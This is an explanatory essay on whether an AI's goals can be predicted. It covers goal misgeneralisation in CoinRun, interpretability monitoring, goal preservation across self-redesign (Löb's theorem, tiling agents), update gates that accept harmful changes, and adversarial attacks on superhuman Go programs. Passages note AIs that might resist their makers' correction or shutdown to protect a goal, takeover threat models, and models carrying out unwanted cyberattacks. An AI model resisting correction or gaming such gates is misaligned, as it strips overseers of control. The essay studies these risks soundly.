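Researchers can also study the inner workings of a network, which is called interpretability. The CoinRun network had one part that chose the moves and another, called the critic, that estimated how many points the agent could expect to earn. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images of the game. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a visible coin made no noticeable difference.

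This confirms that the agent hadn't learned to value coins, but it doesn't reveal one true goal. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the part that chose the moves sent the agent through it. Anyone who inferred the goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

Examining a model's internal activity can help to distinguish a strange goal from a mistaken belief. The two need different corrections: an agent may take a wrong turn because it is mistaken about where the target is, or because it is pursuing a different goal. Arghal and colleagues trained small programs to read GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity while it moved around the grid. From this activity they recovered a rough map, including approximately where the model believed it and the target were, and found that its moves were broadly consistent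 with the map.

Researchers can also usefully predict and change a model's behaviour without identifying its goal. Fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on some questions much more than on others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning could help predict how badly it would answer afterwards. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of harmful answers from zero to 40.7%. They then pushed its internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, which cut the rate to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method.

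*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to aim at a full understanding of how networks work, now concentrates on research that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Another is that Claude and other systems have done things nobody wanted, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a similar move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks.

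Some of the new tools translate a model's internal activity into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improvement to one that lists concepts the model is using partway through its calculations. Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy direct monitoring of a model's internal activity. Tools like these are better suited to finding out what a model is processing now than what goals it would pursue if it had far more power.

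### Can makers choose a goal by training?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that the makers of a trained system can't predict what it will want. Hanson's critical review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), paraphrases their starting point as the claim that knowing how evolution or training shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances. The usual illustration is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people mostly want things like good food and love. Wanting these used to lead to children, but contraception has made the connection much looser.

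CoinRun shows that this can happen in a neural network and that a small amount of well-chosen training can prevent it. Critics of the book put more weight on the second kind of evidence. Unlike evolution, developers can test a model, find that it is pursuing the wrong goal and train it again. Armstrong and colleagues did something like this with a CoinRun agent that produced two guesses about what it had been given points for. After a person picked the right guess, the agent trained on it and collected 71.70% of the coins.

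No early human had the concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't have made anyone want it directly. But a language model that has read a large part of what people have written already has some concept of honesty or of following instructions, and training may only need to draw on it. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* goes further, arguing that people's own values form by fairly simple processes that aren't very different from those used to train networks.

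Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seemed "pretty well aligned", but he was still very worried about future ones. These views are compatible. People who use a chatbot every day can extrapolate from its past behaviour, as Maia-2 does with human chess players, and predict that it will probably be polite and helpful tomorrow. They don't need to know its goal, as someone who forecasts a win for Kasparov does.

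Extrapolation works best when future conditions resemble past ones. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* takes the central worry of Yudkowsky and Soares's book to be that nobody can predict what AI systems will do once they are much more powerful and have many more options than they had in training. It calls the argument much weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares claim, and rejects the near-certainty of disaster that it attributes to Yudkowsky. This is a dispute about how likely developers are to fail to give a system the goal they want, and even a modest chance of that failure would undermine a forecast that assumes they succeed.

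The two sides disagree mainly about how far good behaviour in training will carry over. Researchers could test CoinRun agents by moving the coin. Developers can't safely test an AI by giving it the power to take over the world, so they must rely on tests that only partly resemble that situation. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the differences will matter a great deal, and a model's good record will be weak evidence of what it would do with that power.

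*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that this worry is serious, but argues that it is less so for AIs of intermediate ability, which could help people make later systems safe. Its main reason is that developers don't have to build AIs that care about long-term results. A model that works on its current task and has no plans for the distant future could have some odd motives without trying to take over. Bostrom's forecaster could also predict very little about such a model, because the model wouldn't be trying to bring about any final state of the world.

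## An AI that designs its own successor

Suppose training does produce an AI with a lasting goal, and it happens to be the goal its makers wanted. If this is a seed AI, its makers chose the first version's goal, but the last version will have most of the power. Their choice decides the outcome only if every version passes the goal on to its successor.

The fourth premise of the goals-only inference is that an AI's successor will share its goal. This could fail because some AI doesn't want its successor to share its goal, or because it does but gets the design wrong.

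### Why an agent would protect its goal

According to Bostrom's argument for goal-content integrity, an AI will judge possible successors by its current goals. Similarly, the founder of a malaria charity would rather hand the charity to a mediocre manager who cares about fighting malaria than to a brilliant one who would spend the money on opera.

Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping the same goal can matter more than survival. A program can copy itself, move to another computer or swap memories with other programs. It therefore matters little whether one particular copy keeps running, as long as something continues to pursue that goal.

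He also describes four circumstances in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose. First, others may be able to see what it wants. If a trading partner expects the agent to break a deal as soon as it profits from doing so, the agent can make keeping its promises a final goal and let the partner inspect the change. Second, others may care about what it wants, which gives it a reason to please or spite them. Third, the agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming more compassionate. Fourth, part of a goal may take up more storage space than it is worth, such as detailed instructions for a situation that will almost certainly never arise.

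Some changes to an agent's goals do little harm to a forecast. Someone who knew that an agent wanted to become compassionate would have predicted that change, and deleting instructions that will never apply hardly affects the result. Changes made as part of a deal are harder to predict, because the new goal depends on whom the agent has to deal with as well as on what it originally wanted.

An AI that can rewrite its goal might also pick one that is easier to achieve. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees how a change will affect its later behaviour and judges the results by its current goal.

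A robot that wants clean floors might be able to change its goal to "floors exactly as they are". If it scores the future by whatever goal it will have by then, the change gets a perfect score and the robot never cleans again. If it uses its present goal, the change scores badly because the robot would stop cleaning. Even then, a robot that doesn't foresee this may make the change by accident.

High intelligence isn't enough to make an agent protect its goal. The agent must also evaluate plans in a particular way, and training may not produce one that does. Bostrom remarks that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those goals are. An AI with equally vague goals might also let them drift.

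### Approving a design without knowing its moves

An AI that does want to pass on its goal still has to check that a proposed successor will pursue it. Like Deep Blue's programmers, it has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. According to Arbital, it also won't know exactly what the successor will see or think. Reasoning about a mind under these conditions is called Vingean reflection.

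One standard way to plan is to start at the end. You work out the best last move in every situation that could arise, then the best second-to-last move given those, and so on back to the present. An agent that could do this for its successor would already know everything the successor would do, so it would have no need to build a smarter agent.

The usual theory of rational choice has a related fault. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that the theory treats the agent as cleanly separated from the world it acts on. An agent that can rewrite its own code is part of that world and has to reason about itself as it would about any other object.

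MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an AI could reason reliably about improved versions of itself. The problem may also come up well before an AI builds a successor. According to Arbital, an agent deciding whether to think for another minute is already doing Vingean reflection, because it has to judge the value of conclusions it hasn't reached.

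The parent can make general claims about its successor without listing the successor's actions. For example, it might be able to show that the successor will have a good reason for whatever it does. The difficulty is finding a kind of good reason that the parent can trust without seeing the particular reason.

### A parent that accepts only proofs

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the strictest kind of good reason, a mathematical proof, in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents". Tiling agents approve successors like themselves, so the same design repeats like tiles on a floor. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a version with simple parts.

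Their agent has a default action, such as doing nothing. It also has a clever component, the suggester, which it doesn't fully trust. The suggester can propose a better action, but only with a formal proof that the action is at least as good as the default. A checker goes through the proof line by line. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested action. Otherwise it takes the default.

A formal proof starts from a fixed list of axioms and uses fixed rules, so a machine can check every step. Fallenstein and Soares don't think anyone could manage the physical world this way, but they expect a self-improving AI to use something like formal logic when it needs to be very sure of a fact about its successor's code.

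Now the agent considers building a child that works in the same way. It can reason as follows:

1. The child's code shows that it will always take its default action or an action with a valid proof.
2. If there is a valid proof that an action is at least as good as the default, then it really is at least as good.
3. So whatever the child does will be at least as good as its default.

Building the child is safe if the child's default is no worse than the parent's. The parent can establish this without foreseeing any of the child's actions, as Vingean reflection requires.

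The parent also acts only on proofs, so it has to prove step 2, even though step 2 looks obvious. If the parent and child use the same axioms, the parent must prove from those axioms that everything provable from them is true.

### Why it can't prove that its proofs are right

In 1955, the logician Martin Löb published a theorem that rules this out. A consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only for statements S that it already proves. The parent could therefore trust the child's proof that an action is good only if the parent could already prove that itself.

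You can follow the reasoning without knowing any logic. Let S be "selling the house for a biscuit is at least as good as doing nothing". Suppose the axioms do prove that if S is provable, then S is true. Using a technique that Kurt Gödel invented, a logician can construct a sentence, L, that amounts to "if L is provable, then S is true". Then:

1. Suppose L is provable.
2. Then "if L is provable, then S is true" is provable, because that is what L amounts to. It is also provable that L is provable, since a machine can check the proof. Putting these together gives a proof of S.
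3. We assumed that if S is provable, then S is true. So S is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if L is provable, then S is true. But that is L, so we have just proved L.
5. L is therefore provable, and it follows that S is true.

An agent whose axioms included the assumption that anything they prove is true could "prove" that any action was at least as good as its default, regardless of how valuable the outcomes were. Fallenstein and Soares note that the agent would conclude that its default was the worst possible policy.

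If S is "0 = 1", the theorem gives Gödel's famous result that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency.

An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, avoids these disasters because it doesn't have blanket trust. But without that trust it can't complete step 2, so it can't use this argument to justify even an obviously safe rewrite. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle.

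Human mathematicians use ZFC and mostly believe what it proves. They can do this because they don't require a ZFC proof before they believe something. An agent that acts only on proofs can't rely on unproven beliefs in this way.

Switching to a different logic doesn't automatically help. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie many models in game theory and philosophy, become inconsistent once an agent can use them to reason about its own reasoning. It offers two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

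### Seven rewrites

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give the parent stronger axioms than the child. Starting with ZFC as T0, we get T1 by adding the assumption that whatever T0 proves is true. Adding the same assumption about T1 gives T2, and so on up to T7.

A parent that uses T7 can trust a child that uses T6, because T7 includes the assumption that T6's proofs are right. The child can then build a grandchild that uses T5. After seven rewrites, the latest descendant uses T0 and can't use this argument to justify another. Starting from T1000 would allow a thousand rewrites, but they would still run out. Each generation could also prove less than the one before, which is a problem if the rewrites are meant to lead to superintelligence.

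Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a 2003 design for a self-improving program, has the same problem. It rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is better than continuing unchanged. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the machine can't rule out that its axioms are inconsistent, in which case they would prove anything. The unchanged machine might then happen to find a faulty proof that recommends the best possible action, so it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than continuing unchanged.

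None of this means that a self-improving AI would lose its goal. An agent that insisted on proof that its successor would share its goal, and couldn't get it, would keep its goal by not improving. The premise, however, requires an agent that keeps its goal while improving. An agent that accepted less than proof could improve, but it would have less assurance about its successor's goal.

### The button that never gets pressed

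It is also dangerous for an agent to trust its successors too much. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. Each day it can press the button or leave it until the next day, when it will be in exactly the same position.

The agent wants the button pressed. On Monday it reasons that on Tuesday it will either press the button or have a sound argument that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way its goal will be met, so it can leave the button alone for now. On Tuesday it reasons the same way about Wednesday, and this repeats every day, so the button never gets pressed.

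This is the procrastination paradox. The agent's goal persists perfectly from day to day but never affects the button, so premise 4 holds and premise 2 fails. The paradox doesn't depend much on formal logic, since it arises for any agent that trusts its later self's reasoning enough.

An agent that used ZFC would press the button on Monday, because it couldn't prove that it was safe to wait. The Löbian obstacle helps in this case. A fix for the obstacle needs to let the agent trust a better successor enough to build it, but not so much that the agent leaves everything to the successor.

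### Repairs that use logic

Fallenstein and Soares describe an earlier result of Fallenstein's in which the axioms needn't get weaker. The result gives an infinite sequence of systems, each of which proves only true statements and can trust the next. An agent can therefore justify successive rewrites indefinitely.

The trust covers only statements that a condition a computer can check holds at every moment, such as "at every time *t*, the AI has not destroyed the world by time *t*". It doesn't cover "somebody will press the button eventually", because no amount of waiting without a press would refute that. To use this result for choosing between actions, Fallenstein and Soares also assume that a computer could calculate the agent's rewards, and that later rewards count for less, so that the total is finite.

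Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented another repair, called model polymorphism, in a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs. The repair is meant for a system that can replace every part of itself, including the part that makes replacements, while still satisfying some safety condition. Their method can justify several replacements in a row, but it needs an extra axiom about very large infinite sets.

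*Vingean Reflection*, an overview of open problems, treats model polymorphism and a repair called the consistency waterfall as solutions to both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. It adds that nobody considers these solutions final, although people have not explained very clearly what is missing.

A more practical suggestion is to let the successor think but not act. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) argues that the first agent then only has to decide whether to accept the successor's conclusions, which is an easier problem. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean a list of parts of its code that it isn't allowed to rewrite. Its makers would choose this limit on its actions in addition to its goal.

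### Repairs that use probability

Real agents usually act because they judge that something is probably a good idea, not because they have proved it. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning, which suggests that the obstacle might come from demanding certainty. But according to Fallenstein and Soares, an early system that used probabilities instead of proofs still ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

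Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and co-authors proposed in 2016, is a more developed theory of this kind. It covers uncertainty about things you could in principle calculate, such as the millionth digit of pi. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to statements about such things and revises them as it computes more. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) explain in *Understanding Trust* that its beliefs only have to be hard to exploit for a bookmaker with limited time to think, not for one who knows every logical consequence of them.

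Garrabrant and his co-authors proved that a reasoner like this comes to trust its later self. Roughly, if it supposes that after more thought it will give a statement a probability of at least 90%, then under that supposition it already gives the statement about 90% or more. It doesn't need to know what the extra thought will consist of, much as a weak player can trust Kasparov without predicting his moves.

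The theorem assumes that the reasoner has already been running for a long time, and Demski and colleagues note that its early beliefs can be almost anything. The reasoner's later self is also the same program with more time to compute, whereas a seed AI may replace its program with a very different one. The theorem concerns beliefs, so it doesn't show that a redesigned agent would keep its goal.

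Demski and colleagues study agents that choose actions. They count an agent as trusting its later self if it wouldn't want to modify that self given the chance. They use a bet to illustrate how some ways of making decisions fail this test.

A being that can predict you perfectly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the being asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the being gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. After heads, paying only loses you $10, so under most decision theories you should refuse. But before the toss, being someone who pays is worth $45 on average. An agent that knew it would refuse would therefore want to rewrite itself into one that pays, so its original way of making decisions wouldn't last.

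An agent that follows updateless decision theory does what it would have wanted to commit itself to in advance, so it pays without having to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent knows that its future choices will follow its decision rule but doesn't know what they will be, so the theorem is consistent with Vinge's principle.

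The assumptions are strong. Each modification may change the agent's response to only one observation. The environment must not reward or punish agents for how they think. And the agent must know how good its future choice will be before it knows what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it, and admit that this last assumption almost violates the principle they set out to follow. They describe their results as mathematical sketches.

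*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the last assumption. If the agent's estimate can be too low by only a small amount, then no modification can look more than that amount better to it than leaving itself alone. As the agent learns, the average error shrinks towards zero. This is an improvement, but the average can shrink to zero even if the agent occasionally makes a bad mistake, and a single mistake may lead it to delete its goal.

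*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a more modest proposal, which is to establish approximate trust in a successor for a limited period instead of fully certifying it. It argues that current systems mainly lack an accurate model of how they process information and make mistakes.

Researchers have made much progress on the original obstacle and can now describe idealised agents that have good reason to trust their later selves. But no theorem here shows that an AI like today's would pass its goal on to a much smarter successor with a different design.

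### How small errors add up

If an AI can't be certain that its successor will keep the goal, it might settle for being fairly sure. How sure it needs to be depends on how many redesigns there are. If each one preserves the goal with probability *p*, and the failures are independent, then

P(goal survives *n* redesigns) = *pⁿ*

| Chance of keeping the goal at each redesign | After 10 redesigns | After 100 | After 1,000 |
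|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If each redesign has a 99% chance of preserving the AI's goal, the goal is more likely to be lost than kept after 69 redesigns. Cutting the chance of failure per redesign to a tenth allows about ten times as many redesigns for the same overall risk.

The table shows what would happen if the risks were constant and independent, and both assumptions could be wrong. It isn't a forecast, since nobody knows the real figures or how many redesigns there would be.

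Smarter designers may make fewer mistakes. Suppose the chance of failing to preserve the goal starts at 1% and halves with every redesign. The goal then has about a 98% chance of surviving, however many redesigns follow, because nearly all the risk comes in the first few. This is probably the best reply to the worry that the goal will drift. But later redesigns may also be more radical and harder to check, which could raise the risk.

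Failures may also be correlated across redesigns. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI's method of checking successors is flawless and a 50% chance that it fails 2% of the time. The first redesign has a 99% chance of being safe, as in the top row of the table. But the chance of surviving 100 redesigns is 57%, rather than the 37% for independent failures, because a flawless method would make all 100 safe.

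The calculation also assumes that an AI either keeps its goal or loses it. A goal might instead change slightly with each successor, and whether that matters depends on the goal. A park-bench maximiser that came to prefer slightly longer benches would still cover the universe in benches, but a small change in what counts as a person's consent could matter a great deal.

### Updates that pass every test

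Today's developers run tests to decide whether to adopt a change to an AI system, and rarely use proofs. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case where an AI proposes changes to itself and an automatic gate, such as a set of tests or another model acting as a reviewer, accepts or rejects them.

No gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else. The proof builds an update that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong in both cases.

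Making the gate partly random doesn't help, because no gate can be right even two-thirds of the time on every update. Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder to construct an update that the gate gets wrong, but such an update still exists.

This is a worst case, and Moser and colleagues stress that it doesn't rule out useful gates or self-improvement. A gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad update, and neither does one that requires proof, although it also rejects infinitely many good ones. If the gate only measures what an update does within a fixed time, the worst-case construction fails because the update doesn't have time to run the gate inside itself.

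A time limit creates a different problem. Suppose a test gives a program ten tasks and counts a task only if the program finishes it within an hour. The original program gets all ten right but takes two hours on each, so it scores zero. Each update makes the program fast at one more task and makes it stop solving another.

| Updates accepted | Right within an hour | Right but too slow | Wrong | Test score | True score |
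|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate correctly accepts every update by its own measure, but the program gets steadily worse by the measure its makers care about. No part of the system is trying to deceive anyone. The drift in the previous table requires something to go wrong by chance, whereas this decline happens with the gate working as designed every time.

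Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit. With three hours per task, the makers would see the true score fall from ten to nine after the first update. But this works only if the makers guess where the losses are. A longer time limit wouldn't reveal that an AI's goals had changed slightly if the change showed only in situations nobody had tested.

### People still choose what comes next

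These theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person isn't a computer program that always returns a verdict. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to keep some decisions outside the automatic loop, though it doesn't mean that people will judge correctly.

In 2026, AI writes much of the code at the leading laboratories, but people are still heavily involved. Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (2026).

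That figure covers code in general and doesn't measure how carefully anyone looked at each change, and many code changes have nothing to do with a model's goals. Still, the process behind it is quite unlike the one in the goals-only inference, in which people set a goal once and the AI does the rest. As long as people decide how to train and test each new model, they have another chance to choose its goal, or at least to notice that the last one went wrong.

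Human checks can make a big difference to the drift calculation. Suppose each time an AI redesigns itself, it has a 99% chance of keeping its goal, which gives the goal a 37% chance of surviving 100 redesigns. If people catch and correct half of the failures, the rate per redesign rises to 99.5% and the chance of surviving all 100 rises to 61%. If they catch nine failures in ten, that chance rises to 90%. It stays at 37% if they approve changes they don't understand.

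Human involvement makes the future easier to control but, in one way, harder to predict. People may change a model's goal on purpose because they have changed their minds or because a competitor has done something different. Someone who knew the first model's goal would also have to predict those later decisions.

A supporter of the inference could reply that people will be able to correct AI systems only until those systems design their successors without help, and that the goal the systems have at that point will be the one that counts. This reply is reasonable, but it means the important goal is the last one people can still correct, rather than the first AI's. It also gives people a reason to work on extending the period in which they can make corrections.

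Whether an AI's makers can correct its goal depends partly on whether the AI lets them. An AI that protects its goal from a badly designed successor has much the same reason to protect that goal from its makers. Demski and colleagues therefore hope to extend their theory to an AI's trust in people. They want to know when an AI would be content to let someone modify it or switch it off, without resisting or trying to influence the decision. If its makers gave it the wrong goal, such an AI would be much safer than one that preserved its goal perfectly.

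## Go programs that lose to weak players, and chess at odds

Even if an AI's goal survives every redesign, the goals-only inference depends on a second premise, that a powerful enough agent will achieve its goal. Kasparov's record and Stockfish's rating seem to support this, but they come almost entirely from normal games in which both sides start level and try to play well. The results can be very different if the opponent is looking for one particular weakness, or if the stronger side starts with pieces missing.

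### Training a bad player to beat a good one

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, a free Go program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates its chance of winning, and a search uses the network to look ahead. Researchers measure the search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

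Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program purely to beat KataGo. It began by playing at random and learned from games against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with old, weak versions. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers moved it to a stronger version, and later they let KataGo search more.

The attacker had no access to the numbers inside KataGo's network. But while looking ahead, it could give the network a position and get KataGo's likely reply, which was enough for it to set traps for a much stronger player.

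A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first successful attacker got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules that Go programs use. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the same attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They trained a new attacker against the patched version. It also beat the original KataGo:

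| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

The attacker plays Go badly. A novice on the research team beat it with both black and white, and in a month of online games against the public it ranked at about 17 kyu, which is beginner level. But it scored 97.3% against KataGo, which by the Elo formula would put it about 620 points above KataGo. A single rating cannot describe a player that beats KataGo and loses to people KataGo would easily beat.

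### A ring that looks safe

Adjacent stones of the same colour form a group. If the opponent fills every empty point next to a group, the whole group comes off the board.

The attacker wins by capturing a large, ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones. The attacker first places a few stones that look dead, and KataGo forms the ring by surrounding them. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could save the ring by connecting it to other stones or capturing some of the stones around it, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late.

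In one game that Wang and colleagues describe, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before the tenth move. The attacker set up the bait on move 20 and began surrounding the ring on move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189, and someone who had played Go for only a few months might have seen how. In games like this, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses one move before the capture.

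David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested why it misjudges large rings in a 2023 comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. The network would probably have to learn a more complicated method to judge large rings correctly than it needs for other groups. Learning it would have helped little, because large rings whose safety is in doubt probably arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself, but never against an opponent that kept making rings on purpose.

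Extra skill didn't always make KataGo safer. An attack that worked on the latest version also worked on one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but failed against an even earlier, weaker version. The researchers suspect that the weakest version understood the danger no better, but made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and that some of these moves happened to save the ring.

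People can use the trick too. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the research team, learned the method from records of the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start with which a human professional would practically never lose to anyone.

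The attacking program did much worse against Go programs it hadn't practised on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. According to a comment on the LessWrong version of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, these programs misjudge the same positions but choose differently between moves that all seem to win easily, so they can spoil the trap by accident.

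### Three attempts at a repair

In December 2022, Wu began starting a small share of KataGo's training games, about 0.08%, from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original attacker could no longer win. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired KataGo, and the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two other repairs. The first ran for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. The second replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a transformer, the type behind most language models, in case the usual design was causing the mistake.

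| Defence | New attack | Visits per move for the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, from a fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
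| Nine-round arms race | Ring, from the same fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't need a ring, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and then a rule against repeating an earlier position stops it from recapturing.

Each defence worked against the attacks it had trained on. After the arms race, KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the earlier attackers. But its training didn't carry over to the new attacks, which mostly used slightly different rings that a person would find no harder to handle. The new attacker that won 81% of games used less than 5% as much computing as the program it beat.

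The arms race did make KataGo harder to beat, since that attacker almost always lost once KataGo searched 4,096 positions. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a plainer account of the research, also notes that attackers needed more computing power to beat the repaired versions than the original.

The transformer result suggests that the usual type of network isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistakes. They think training against a much larger and more varied set of attacks might eventually work. In their arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them.

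KataGo has since added support for transformers, mainly because they play better for the same amount of computing. Tseng and colleagues cite a study in which a part-transformer network handled ring positions better than the usual kind of network but still got some wrong, so using transformers may help without solving the problem. Wu says in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that strong Go programs are superhuman on average but not in the worst cases.

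### Chess without a rook

Chess players sometimes even up a game by having the stronger player start without a piece, which they call playing at odds. Several people working independently of the main Leela project have adapted its chess engine specifically for these games, and their versions often win from positions in which a grandmaster would normally resign.

Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs these bots on his home computers, describes three matches between Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). Nakamura drew a match of very fast games when Leela played without a queen, lost 14–2 when it played without a knight, and lost 9.5–4.5 when it played without a rook. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports an earlier match in which Leela played without a knight against another grandmaster,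 Awonder Liang. Liang lost six and drew four of the ten games at three minutes each plus two seconds a move. He won one and drew three of the other four games.

Joel Benjamin, an older and lower-rated grandmaster, then played Leela at a classical time limit, which allows hours for a game. Leela started each game without a knight. Kaufman reported in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) that Benjamin led 4–3 with one game left, so he could no longer lose the match.

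Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) cover the more recent games. A draw counts as half a point in the table.

| Leela starts without | Opponent | Time for each player | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes) | 14 out of 16 |
| Knight | Liang | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 8 out of 10 |
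| Knight | Benjamin | Classical | 3 out of the first 7 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 9.5 out of 14 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 44.5 out of 59 |
| Rook | Jerusalem club players, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 22 out of 31 |
| Queen, while the opponent lacks a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | 14 out of 34 |

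Xiong won a $300 prize in March 2026 for being the first titled player to come out ahead in the queen-for-knight games. Several other grandmasters tried and failed.

Leela has the same goal in every row, so to predict who will win, you also need to know which piece is missing, how good the opponent is and how long the opponent has to think. In the Jerusalem games, Leela still moved at blitz speed, so the longer time limit helped only the humans. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a player rated about 2400 would score about 50% with an extra rook at the longer time limit. In blitz, Leela without a rook has had a performance rating of about 2909 against top grandmasters. If that figure holds against weaker players, the 2400-rated player would score only about 5% in blitz.

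These numbers are rough because many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers who were probably better than their ratings, and because Leela tends to accept early draws, which favor a weaker opponent.

The odds bots win by avoiding exchanges and keeping the position complicated until the human makes a mistake, rather than by playing the objectively best moves. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that it matters much more to create and maintain tension, even if that means giving up another pawn or two. In Jerusalem, no player beat Leela at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some lost with 90–92%.

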